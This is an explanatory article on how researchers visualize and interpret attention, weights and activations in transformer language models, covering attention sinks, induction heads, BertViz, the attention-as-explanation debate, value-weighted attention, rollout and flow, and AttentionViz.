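# Visualizing attention, weights and activations in transformer language models

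## What there is to draw: attention, weights and activations

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and repeatedly mixes and transforms those vectors to predict what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. Nearly everything inside them is a matrix, or table of numbers, and these tables are too large and numerous to read, so researchers draw them. The usual drawing is a heatmap, a grid in which the colour of each cell shows the size of one number. Other drawings use points on a plane or lines between words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer for machine translation, already included pictures of its attention in an appendix.

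### From a token to a prediction

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols that it handles as single units. A lookup table supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that many visualizations use because it is open and manageable. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

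Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block widens the vector, typically three or four times, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. Elhage and colleagues report that feed-forward blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a display limited to attention leaves out most of the trained parameters. After the last layer, an output matrix converts each token's vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

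During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in the text at once. A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, which include the answer. This mask gives most attention pictures their triangular outline.

### One row of attention, by hand

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors (64 numbers each in GPT-2 small): a query, which encodes what the token looks for, a key, which encodes what it can be matched on, and a value, which holds what it passes on. The head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and summing. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and all keys as the rows of $K$, the whole calculation is

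$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key and $M$ is the causal mask, with 0 on and below the diagonal and $-\infty$ above it. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it.

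Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Suppose the third token of a text has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first token, the second and itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 7, 5 and 6 would give the same three weights.

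Now let every token in a four-token text follow the same rule, with a score of 2 for the first token, 1 for itself and 0 for anything between. The rows stack into an attention matrix, with the attending tokens down the side and the attended tokens along the top:

| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| **sat** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | |
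| **down** | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Replacing each number in the table with a shade, darker for larger values, produces a heatmap with a dark stripe down the left edge, a fainter diagonal and an empty upper triangle. The stripe fades from 1.00 to 0.61, although the first token's score never changes, because each row divides attention among one more token than the row above. Many colour scales make the empty cells look the same as the pale ones, even though the mask rules out attention in the empty cells and the head just gives little weight to the pale ones.

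### What the heatmap leaves out of a head

The head uses its attention weights to mix the values. The third token receives 0.67 of the first token's value, 0.09 of the second's and 0.24 of its own. An output matrix brings the mixture back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that this operation splits into two parts. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where a head attends, and it is the only part that an attention heatmap shows. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there and how that affects the output.

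Attention weights can be misleading when value vectors differ in size. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector close to zero copies almost nothing, yet it is the darkest cell in its row. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector, so that the colour shows how much the head copies. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) sorted 600 maps adjusted in a similar way and found fewer blocks than in the raw maps, although stripes remained prominent on three tasks among the heads that survived pruning.

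A second gap remains even after weighting by value, because by the middle of the model, the vector at a token's position also holds information that earlier heads brought in from other positions. A dark cell in the column for "cat" shows attention to everything accumulated at that position, and the word "cat" may be a small part of it. Partly for this reason, researchers dispute how far attention weights explain a model's output.

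### Three kinds of numbers, and how many

The word "weights" has two meanings here. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. Attention weights are the entries of $A$. The model computes them anew for each text, along with the activations, which are the vectors in the residual stream and inside the blocks. The table gives rough counts for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on a text of 256 tokens.

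| | Changes with the text? | Amount | If the text doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | About 85 million in the layers, plus the embedding | Same |
| Residual stream | Yes | 256 × 768, or about 197,000 numbers, after each layer | Twice as many |
| Attention matrices | Yes | 144 matrices of 256 × 256, or 9.4 million cells | Four times as many |

Larger models have more of all three. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,024 heads for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 5,120 for the 70B version and 16,128 for the 405B. On a text of 4,000 tokens, each head produces a matrix of 16 million cells, about twice as many as a 4K screen has pixels, so a display has to merge cells, crop or leave heads out.

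Weights are hard to read from a heatmap because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If you rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before, but a heatmap of one of those matrices would look completely different. The rows and columns gain a fixed meaning only when someone multiplies the matrices out into tokens, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000, a single OV circuit then has some 2.5 billion entries.

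In trained models, though, the axes are not all alike. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced what they call massive activations in the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates of a few tokens, the values persist through most of the network, and late blocks cancel them by adding their opposites. The blocks in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those coordinates. A drawing of such a model's residual stream on an ordinary colour scale will show a few bright vertical lines and little else.

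### The common shapes

Much of the vocabulary for attention maps comes from work on BERT, a 2018 Google transformer whose tokens attend both backwards and forwards, so its maps fill the whole square. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) sorted these maps by eye into five types: vertical, diagonal, vertical plus diagonal, block, and heterogeneous (the remainder). Most of these types also appear in causal models, whose maps lack the upper triangle.

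A vertical stripe means that many tokens attend to the same one, usually the first. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) call such a token an attention sink. They attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes the weights in each row sum to one. A head must therefore put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible to every later one. They found that the effect depends almost entirely on the token's position, not on which word is there. When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens alongside the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60.

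It is less clear why training produces sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which many layers of averaging make the tokens' vectors too alike, because a head that attends mostly to a token with a small value vector adds almost nothing to the average. One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B fits this explanation well. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. Its value vector is largest for the apostrophe and smallest for the first token. Sinks are also more common in larger models. The share of heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average rises from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B.

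Barbero and colleagues go further and call sinks necessary for learning from long texts. That looks too strong, since Sun and colleagues suppressed them without any loss in language modelling. A sink can also carry global information that shapes the output, according to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text. So a stripe means that a head is probably idle on this text, but to confirm it, a researcher has to inspect the values or run an ablation, which means removing the head and measuring what changes.

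A previous-token head appears as a line just below the main diagonal, with each row darkest one column to the left of its own token. The pattern is seldom this clear in real examples. PyTorch's *Inside the Matrix* (2023), a tool and tutorial for drawing matrix multiplication in three dimensions, shows a head in the middle of GPT-2 small with a strong but uneven diagonal and a filled first column. Its attention alternates between the nearest tokens and the first token as the sequence progresses.

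A diagonal further from the main one may belong to an induction head. Such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. If a sequence of 50 random tokens appears twice in a row, token 51 is the same as token 1, so the head attends from token 51 to token 2, from 52 to 3, and so on. It always attends 49 places back, which draws a straight line across the lower half of the map. Repetition in ordinary prose is scattered, so it produces only short fragments of such lines.

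The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first writes into each position which token came just before it. The induction head then builds its keys from that information, so the key at token 2 in effect encodes "preceded by token 1", and the query at token 51 matches it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) distinguishes prefix matching from copying. The offset diagonal is evidence of prefix matching. Copying happens in the OV circuit, and establishing it requires measuring whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

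In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) included behavior on repeated random tokens in their definition of induction heads, because knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help a model predict them. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model getting better at predicting a text as it processes more of it. They studied 34 models and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence for "most" as strong and causal in small models without feed-forward layers, but only correlational in large models. The circuit also seems to be simple in the weights, at least in a simplified setting. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter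 space, and found that 3 of them account for the head's appearance.

Some distant diagonals have causes other than repetition. *VSPrefill* (2026) found lines at fixed long-range offsets in several first-layer heads of Qwen3-4B and traced them to the way the model encodes position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) uses a threshold instead of visual inspection, calling a head "slash-dominant" if its average attention along some diagonal exceeds a set value. The calculation leaves out positions 1 to 4, where sinks would otherwise dominate the average. To tell an induction line from a positional one, one can change the length of the repeated passage, which moves only the induction line.

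Blocks appear when tokens attend broadly within a segment, such as one of two sentences in BERT's input. In a causal model, the mask reduces a block on the main diagonal to a triangle. If the segment is the whole text, the head is uniform. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found uniform heads mainly in the lower layers of Gemma-3-4B, while most of the model's heads showed either a sink or a diagonal. Language models also produce patterns that don't fit the older categories well. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes square structures crossed by diagonals that recur at different scales, and calls for a finer taxonomy. A head can also be important even if its map has no visible shape. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) gives the example of retrieval heads, which pick out relevant passages from a long text and whose maps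 look random.

### Colour, scale and averaging

A token that spreads its attention evenly over $i$ visible tokens gives each a weight of $1/i$, which is 0.1 in row 10 and 0.001 in row 1,000. On a linear colour scale, the lower rows of a map therefore look paler, even though each row still sums to one and the head is no less active there. With 256 shades, an evenly spread row becomes indistinguishable from blank at around row 510. One remedy is to multiply row $i$ by $i$, so that an even share is 1 in every row and a value of 3 means three times that share. The drawback is that the values then span a huge range, since a token that receives all the attention in row 1,000 has a value of 1,000.

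A logarithmic scale can show such ranges. It gives the step from 0.001 to 0.01 as much of the colour range as the step from 0.1 to 1, which brings out faint structure but also makes negligible weights look important. Zero has no logarithm, so the scale needs a minimum value, which determines how much of the map appears as background.

Side-by-side maps can share one scale or use separate ones. Suppose the largest attention weight is 0.95 in one head and 0.04 in another. With separate scales, both maps reach the darkest shade and look equally strong, but on a shared linear scale the second is almost blank. Separate scales are fine for finding patterns within each map, but any claim that one head or model attends more strongly than another requires a shared scale, and preferably the numbers as well. Model weights and activations can be negative, so they also need a scale with a neutral colour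 at zero and a different colour on each side.

Averaging reduces the number of pictures but can produce patterns that no head has. If one head always attends to the first token and another always to the previous one, their average is a stripe and a diagonal at half strength, much like the GPT-2 head described above that does divide its attention. Averaging over texts preserves patterns that depend on position but weakens those that depend on content. Xiao and colleagues averaged over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each, which suited their purpose, and the stripe at the first token stood out in nearly every layer of Llama-2-7B. An induction head would barely show up in such an average, since its target differs from one sentence to the next. They also drew the scores before the softmax. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights but shifts the colour of the whole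 row, so readers can compare cells within a row of such a map but not safely between rows.

Some displays plot each vector as a point instead of showing it in a grid. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the few directions in which they vary most. t-SNE and UMAP arrange them on a plane so that near neighbours stay near, but the distances between far-apart clusters mean little. Points can also represent things other than tokens. Olsson and colleagues treated each saved stage of a model's training as a point, with the model's log-likelihoods on 10,000 fixed tokens as its coordinates, and used PCA to trace how different models develop.

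## BertViz: attention in one sentence drawn as lines between words

BertViz, an open-source tool by Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center, prints a text twice, in two columns, and draws lines between the words to show attention. In a heatmap, the reader has to trace each dark cell back to one word at the side and one at the top. BertViz extends a tool that Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, released in 2017 with Google's Tensor2Tensor library. Jones's tool was built for translation models and overlays the attention of several heads in a layer. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) adapted it to BERT and GPT-2 and added two views, one of the whole model and one of the inside of a single head.

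### What the lines encode

The head view keeps Jones's design, with lines running from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right. A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. The user chooses a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to hide the lines from the others. For BERT, which often takes two sentences at once, a filter can restrict the display to attention from one sentence to the other.

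In this view, unlike in a heatmap, a previous-token head appears as parallel lines, each slanting up by one word, and an attention sink appears as a fan of lines meeting at the first word. A head that spreads its attention evenly produces many faint lines, which are easy to overlook. The view works best for a sentence and a few heads, because the number of lines grows quickly with the length of the text. In a causal model, each head has 55 lines for a text of 10 tokens and 5,050 for a text of 100 tokens, or about 60,000 for a layer of 12 heads. Later tools pool many texts in one picture or merge tokens into sentences.

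The model view shows all the heads as a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each thumbnail is a miniature head view without readable words, and clicking on it enlarges it. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 patterns for every input (Vig, 2019, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*). The printed examples of this view show only 36 of 144 heads for GPT-2 small and 24 of 144 for BERT-base. The thumbnails are useful for finding heads whose patterns have a known shape. In BERT, for example, heads that connect two sentences form a cross-hatch, so someone studying how the model detects paraphrases can find them quickly.

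The neuron view shows, from left to right, how one head calculates the attention weights for one token. The first column shows the token's query as a strip of 64 coloured cells, and the second shows the key of every token it can attend to. The third shows each key multiplied by the query, cell by cell. The last two show the sum of those products for each key and the attention weight after the softmax. Blue marks positive numbers and orange negative ones, with stronger colour for larger values, and the thickness of the connecting lines again shows the attention weight. A reader can see which of the 64 positions produced a high score. None of the three views shows the value vectors, which Vig left for future work.

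### Three uses on GPT-2

Vig's first example concerns gender bias. Vig gave GPT-2 small two prompts in which a doctor asks a nurse a question. The prompts differed only in the next word, "She" or "He". The continuation after "She" implied that the nurse was speaking, and the one after "He" implied that the doctor was. Vig then found a head whose lines seem to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In that head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig concluded only that the model may encode gender bias, which is reasonable given the text it generated. The lines point to this head as a possible source of the bias, but nobody had yet changed the head to see whether the continuation changed too.

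In the second example, the model view showed many of GPT-2's heads sending all their attention to the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text lacks the property it responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position to receive such attention. Four years later, Xiao and colleagues named tokens that receive attention in this way attention sinks.

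For the third, Vig used the neuron view on a head whose attention fades steadily with distance. The head's query vectors were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the pattern seemed to depend little on the words. A few of the 64 positions in the vectors appeared to cause the fading, because their query-key products fell as the distance grew. Vig proposed altering those positions to control how far back the head attends, perhaps farther for scientific texts than for children's stories, but did not try it.

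### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

In all three examples, a thick line may not mean that the word influenced the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether it does, using models from before transformers became dominant. Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages those vectors, using one row of attention weights for each text, and the average determines the answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions.

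They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Depending on the dataset and class, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because its vector for one word also holds information about the word's neighbours, so attention to the vector isn't attention to the word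 alone. The vectors in a transformer's later layers have the same problem.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but produce almost the same output. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". The adversarial weights moved the attention to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was the notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in those notes are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

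In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial search. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and had run a new search for each text. A film review in their data has about 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

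They replied with four tests on the same kind of model. In the first, they fixed the attention to be uniform and retrained the model. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the second, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. It was stable for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less impressive.

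The third test was whether the weights would help another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that sees each word in isolation and made it combine the words using weights from outside the network. For the fourth test, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending differently. These adversarial models classified as accurately as the originals, but their attention could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search without changing the predictions. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. In its last row, the simple network uses the weights of an adversarial model.

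| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews | Review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
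| Simple network, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Ordinary training therefore puts information about which words matter into the attention weights. But the adversarial models show that a network can reach the same predictions with very different attention, so a picture of the weights can't be the only possible account of a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. Attention can supply plausible explanations more easily than faithful ones.

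The argument continued for years, and according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side had definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argued that the formal arguments against attention were incorrect. The original experiments examined one row of weights on top of a recurrent network, whereas a language model has hundreds or thousands of heads in many layers. Researchers therefore have to ask the question again for each way of reading those heads.

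### A large weight on a short vector

The thickness of a line, like the colour of a heatmap cell, does not depend on the length of the value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. BertViz would draw the first line nine times as thick, although the second token contributes more than five times as much.

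Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the product instead. Their value-weighted attention from token $i$ to token $j$ is

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector entering the head at token $j$, and $f$ applies the value and output matrices (with $b_V$ a constant the model adds to each value). Including the output matrix matters because it can stretch some value vectors and shrink others before they reach the residual stream.

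They ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that the model gives very large weights to full stops, commas and [SEP], a marker that separates two passages. After value-weighting, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For [SEP], the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the attention was strong. BERT also seems to use vector length to play down common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the attention weights hardly depended on frequency.

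The same correction helped on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention value. In the best layer, the error rate measured against human alignments was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with value-weighted ones. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

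Length still isn't enough, because contributions can point in different directions. If the two vectors in the example point in opposite directions, their sum has length 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41, and the token with nine tenths of the attention has reduced the head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by measuring how far each contribution points along the output $o_i$:

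$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, f(x_j))$$

These contribution weights sum to one but can be negative. In the example they are −0.22 and 1.22.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much the prediction error changed. With a good measure, removing the highest-ranked tokens should harm predictions and removing the lowest-ranked should not. Raw attention performed worst in every comparison, value-weighting improved on it, and adding direction brought the largest gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token.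 Those percentages don't show that contribution weights are accurate, only how closely attention matches them. The removal tests provide independent evidence, although they left out the sink tokens, whose removal does disproportionate damage.

Sinks affect a head's output more than their short value vectors suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank them towards zero, prediction error rose steadily. They propose that the sink cancels the small amounts of unwanted information that a head collects from many weakly attended tokens. When a head's lines converge on the first word, the sink may therefore be reducing the head's output, which a display of value lengths alone would not show.

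### Rollout and flow: attention traced through the layers

Value-weighting corrects the picture of a single layer, but it doesn't undo the mixing of tokens in the layers before it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual stream, through which each token keeps its own vector. They give attention and the residual stream equal shares, so layer $l$ becomes

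$$W_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

where $A_l$ is the averaged attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices across the layers, with later layers on the left.

Take a causal model with two layers and three tokens, and suppose the attention matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

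Mixing each with the identity gives

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.52 & 0.48 & 0\\ 0.28 & 0.24 & 0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the third token attends mostly to the second (0.6) and much less to the first (0.2). Rollout gives the first token a slightly higher score than the second, 0.28 against 0.24. The first token's score is the sum of three routes by which its information can reach the third token. The information can stay at the first position in layer 1 and move to the third in layer 2 (0.1 × 1 = 0.10), pass through the second token (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), or move to the third position in layer 1 and stay there (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

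Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from an input token to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The first token's three routes carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The second token's total is 0.4 and the third's is 0.6. These totals don't sum to one because each token's flow is computed separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. With more layers, routes share pipes, and finding the largest total requires a maximum-flow algorithm. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments because this computation is slow.

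Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and all the correlations were low: 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with one, rollout and flow would favour early tokens unless users corrected for how many positions can attend to each token.

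Jin, Dong and Li (2026) confirmed that warning in *RIFT*, where they tested uncorrected rollout and flow on three Qwen3 models and a Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts asked the model to retrieve a fact from the text. They replaced 12 tokens per prompt, one at a time, with others of the same kind and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens by position, from earliest to latest. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the average correlation with the measured effects was 0.14 for flow and 0.32 for rollout.

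Early tokens score highly because they have so many routes to the end. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the final position from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back. Most are extremely weak, but rollout and flow add them together. Jin and colleagues instead score a token by its best single route. They assign each step a resistance of one divided by its weight, add the resistances along the route, and take one divided by the smallest total. In the three-token example, this reverses the order of the first two tokens:

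| Influence on the third token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Best single route | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the best-route score correlated with the measured effects at about 0.68 and ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts. Single substitutions are noisy, and the score predicted the effect of one almost as well as a second substitution of the same token did.

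Raw attention did better in these results than the 2019 dispute would suggest. The best route from the answer word was nearly always a direct jump to the final position, so the largest single attention weight from the final position to a token, taken across layers after averaging the heads, predicted influence only somewhat less well than the best route. It trailed by 0.07 and 0.11 on the Wikipedia questions, where value-weighting slightly lowered the best-route score. This need not contradict Cunningham and Muça Cirone, who removed value vectors inside every layer and measured errors across whole texts, while Jin and colleagues changed one input token and looked at one answer. Retrieving a fact also suits attention unusually well, since the model has to copy a particular word. Most of the prompts were synthetic, none was longer than 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token.

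Rollout and flow ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and averaging the heads can hide an important one. They also assume that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. If a layer's heads give 0.9 of their attention on average to a sink at the first token, rollout attributes 45% of each token's new vector to the first token, even if the sink's value vectors are almost zero. Because all the weights are positive, neither method can represent one token cancelling another. Using the best route avoids the bias towards early tokens but still has the other omissions.

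Intervening on the head itself avoids most of these assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) copies a head's output from a run on one input into a run on another, a technique called patching, and records how much the probability of the answer changes. It then multiplies that change by the head's value-weighted attention to each token. Patching could also test Vig's pronoun head, by inserting the head's output from the "She" prompt into GPT-2's run on the "He" prompt and checking whether the continuation now treats the nurse as the speaker.

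## AttentionViz and HeadVis: one attention head seen over many texts

BertViz shows what a head does with one sentence chosen by the user, but the head may do something different on most other text. Several studies of narrow tasks had found heads in GPT-2 small that systematically favoured the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* examined one of these heads across the whole range of training text and found a single main role. When earlier layers are about to predict a token that already appears in the text, the head lowers that token's probability, which makes the model's predictions better calibrated overall. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

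Few attention heads seem to have a single role. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. A label based on one task may therefore describe only one of a head's roles, or a side effect of some more general behaviour. The interactive tools AttentionViz and HeadVis reduce this risk by showing a head's behaviour over many texts at once.

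### Queries and keys as points in one space

In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted the query and key vectors from which the attention matrix is computed. They ran BERT and GPT-2 small on 200 sentences and drew every token's query and key as points in one scatter plot per head, with about 10,000 points in each plot. If a query lies near a key, the head probably attends from the query's token to the key's token.

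Distance can stand in for attention because of an identity from school geometry:

$$\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

The last term contains the product $q \cdot k$, which is the attention score before scaling and softmax. If all the vectors had the same length, the first two terms would be constant, and a smaller distance would always mean a higher score. When lengths vary, a more distant key can score higher than a nearer one. For example, a query at (1, 0) scores 1 with a key at the same point but 3 with a key two units away at (3, 0). Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the softmax would give the distant key 0.88 of the attention. Yeh and colleagues therefore preferred cosine distance, which compares only the vectors' directions. It tracked the scores better than ordinary distance in most of their trials.

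They also made two adjustments before plotting. A head's queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so that no query is near any key. Adding one vector $v$ to every key moves the clouds together, and the scores become

$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v$$

The extra term $q \cdot v$ is the same for every key a given query can attend to, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Yeh and colleagues chose $v$ to be the average query minus the average key, which gives both clouds the same centre. A reader can compare how close several keys are to one query. But because the extra term differs between queries, a query that lies closer to its keys than another query does to its own doesn't necessarily attend more strongly.

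The second adjustment rescales the queries and keys. Multiplying every query by a number $c$ and dividing every key by $c$ leaves all the query-key products unchanged. Without this step, some of GPT-2's queries would form a tight cluster surrounded by widely spread keys. Yeh and colleagues chose the $c$ that made distance best match the attention score, with more emphasis on nearby pairs.

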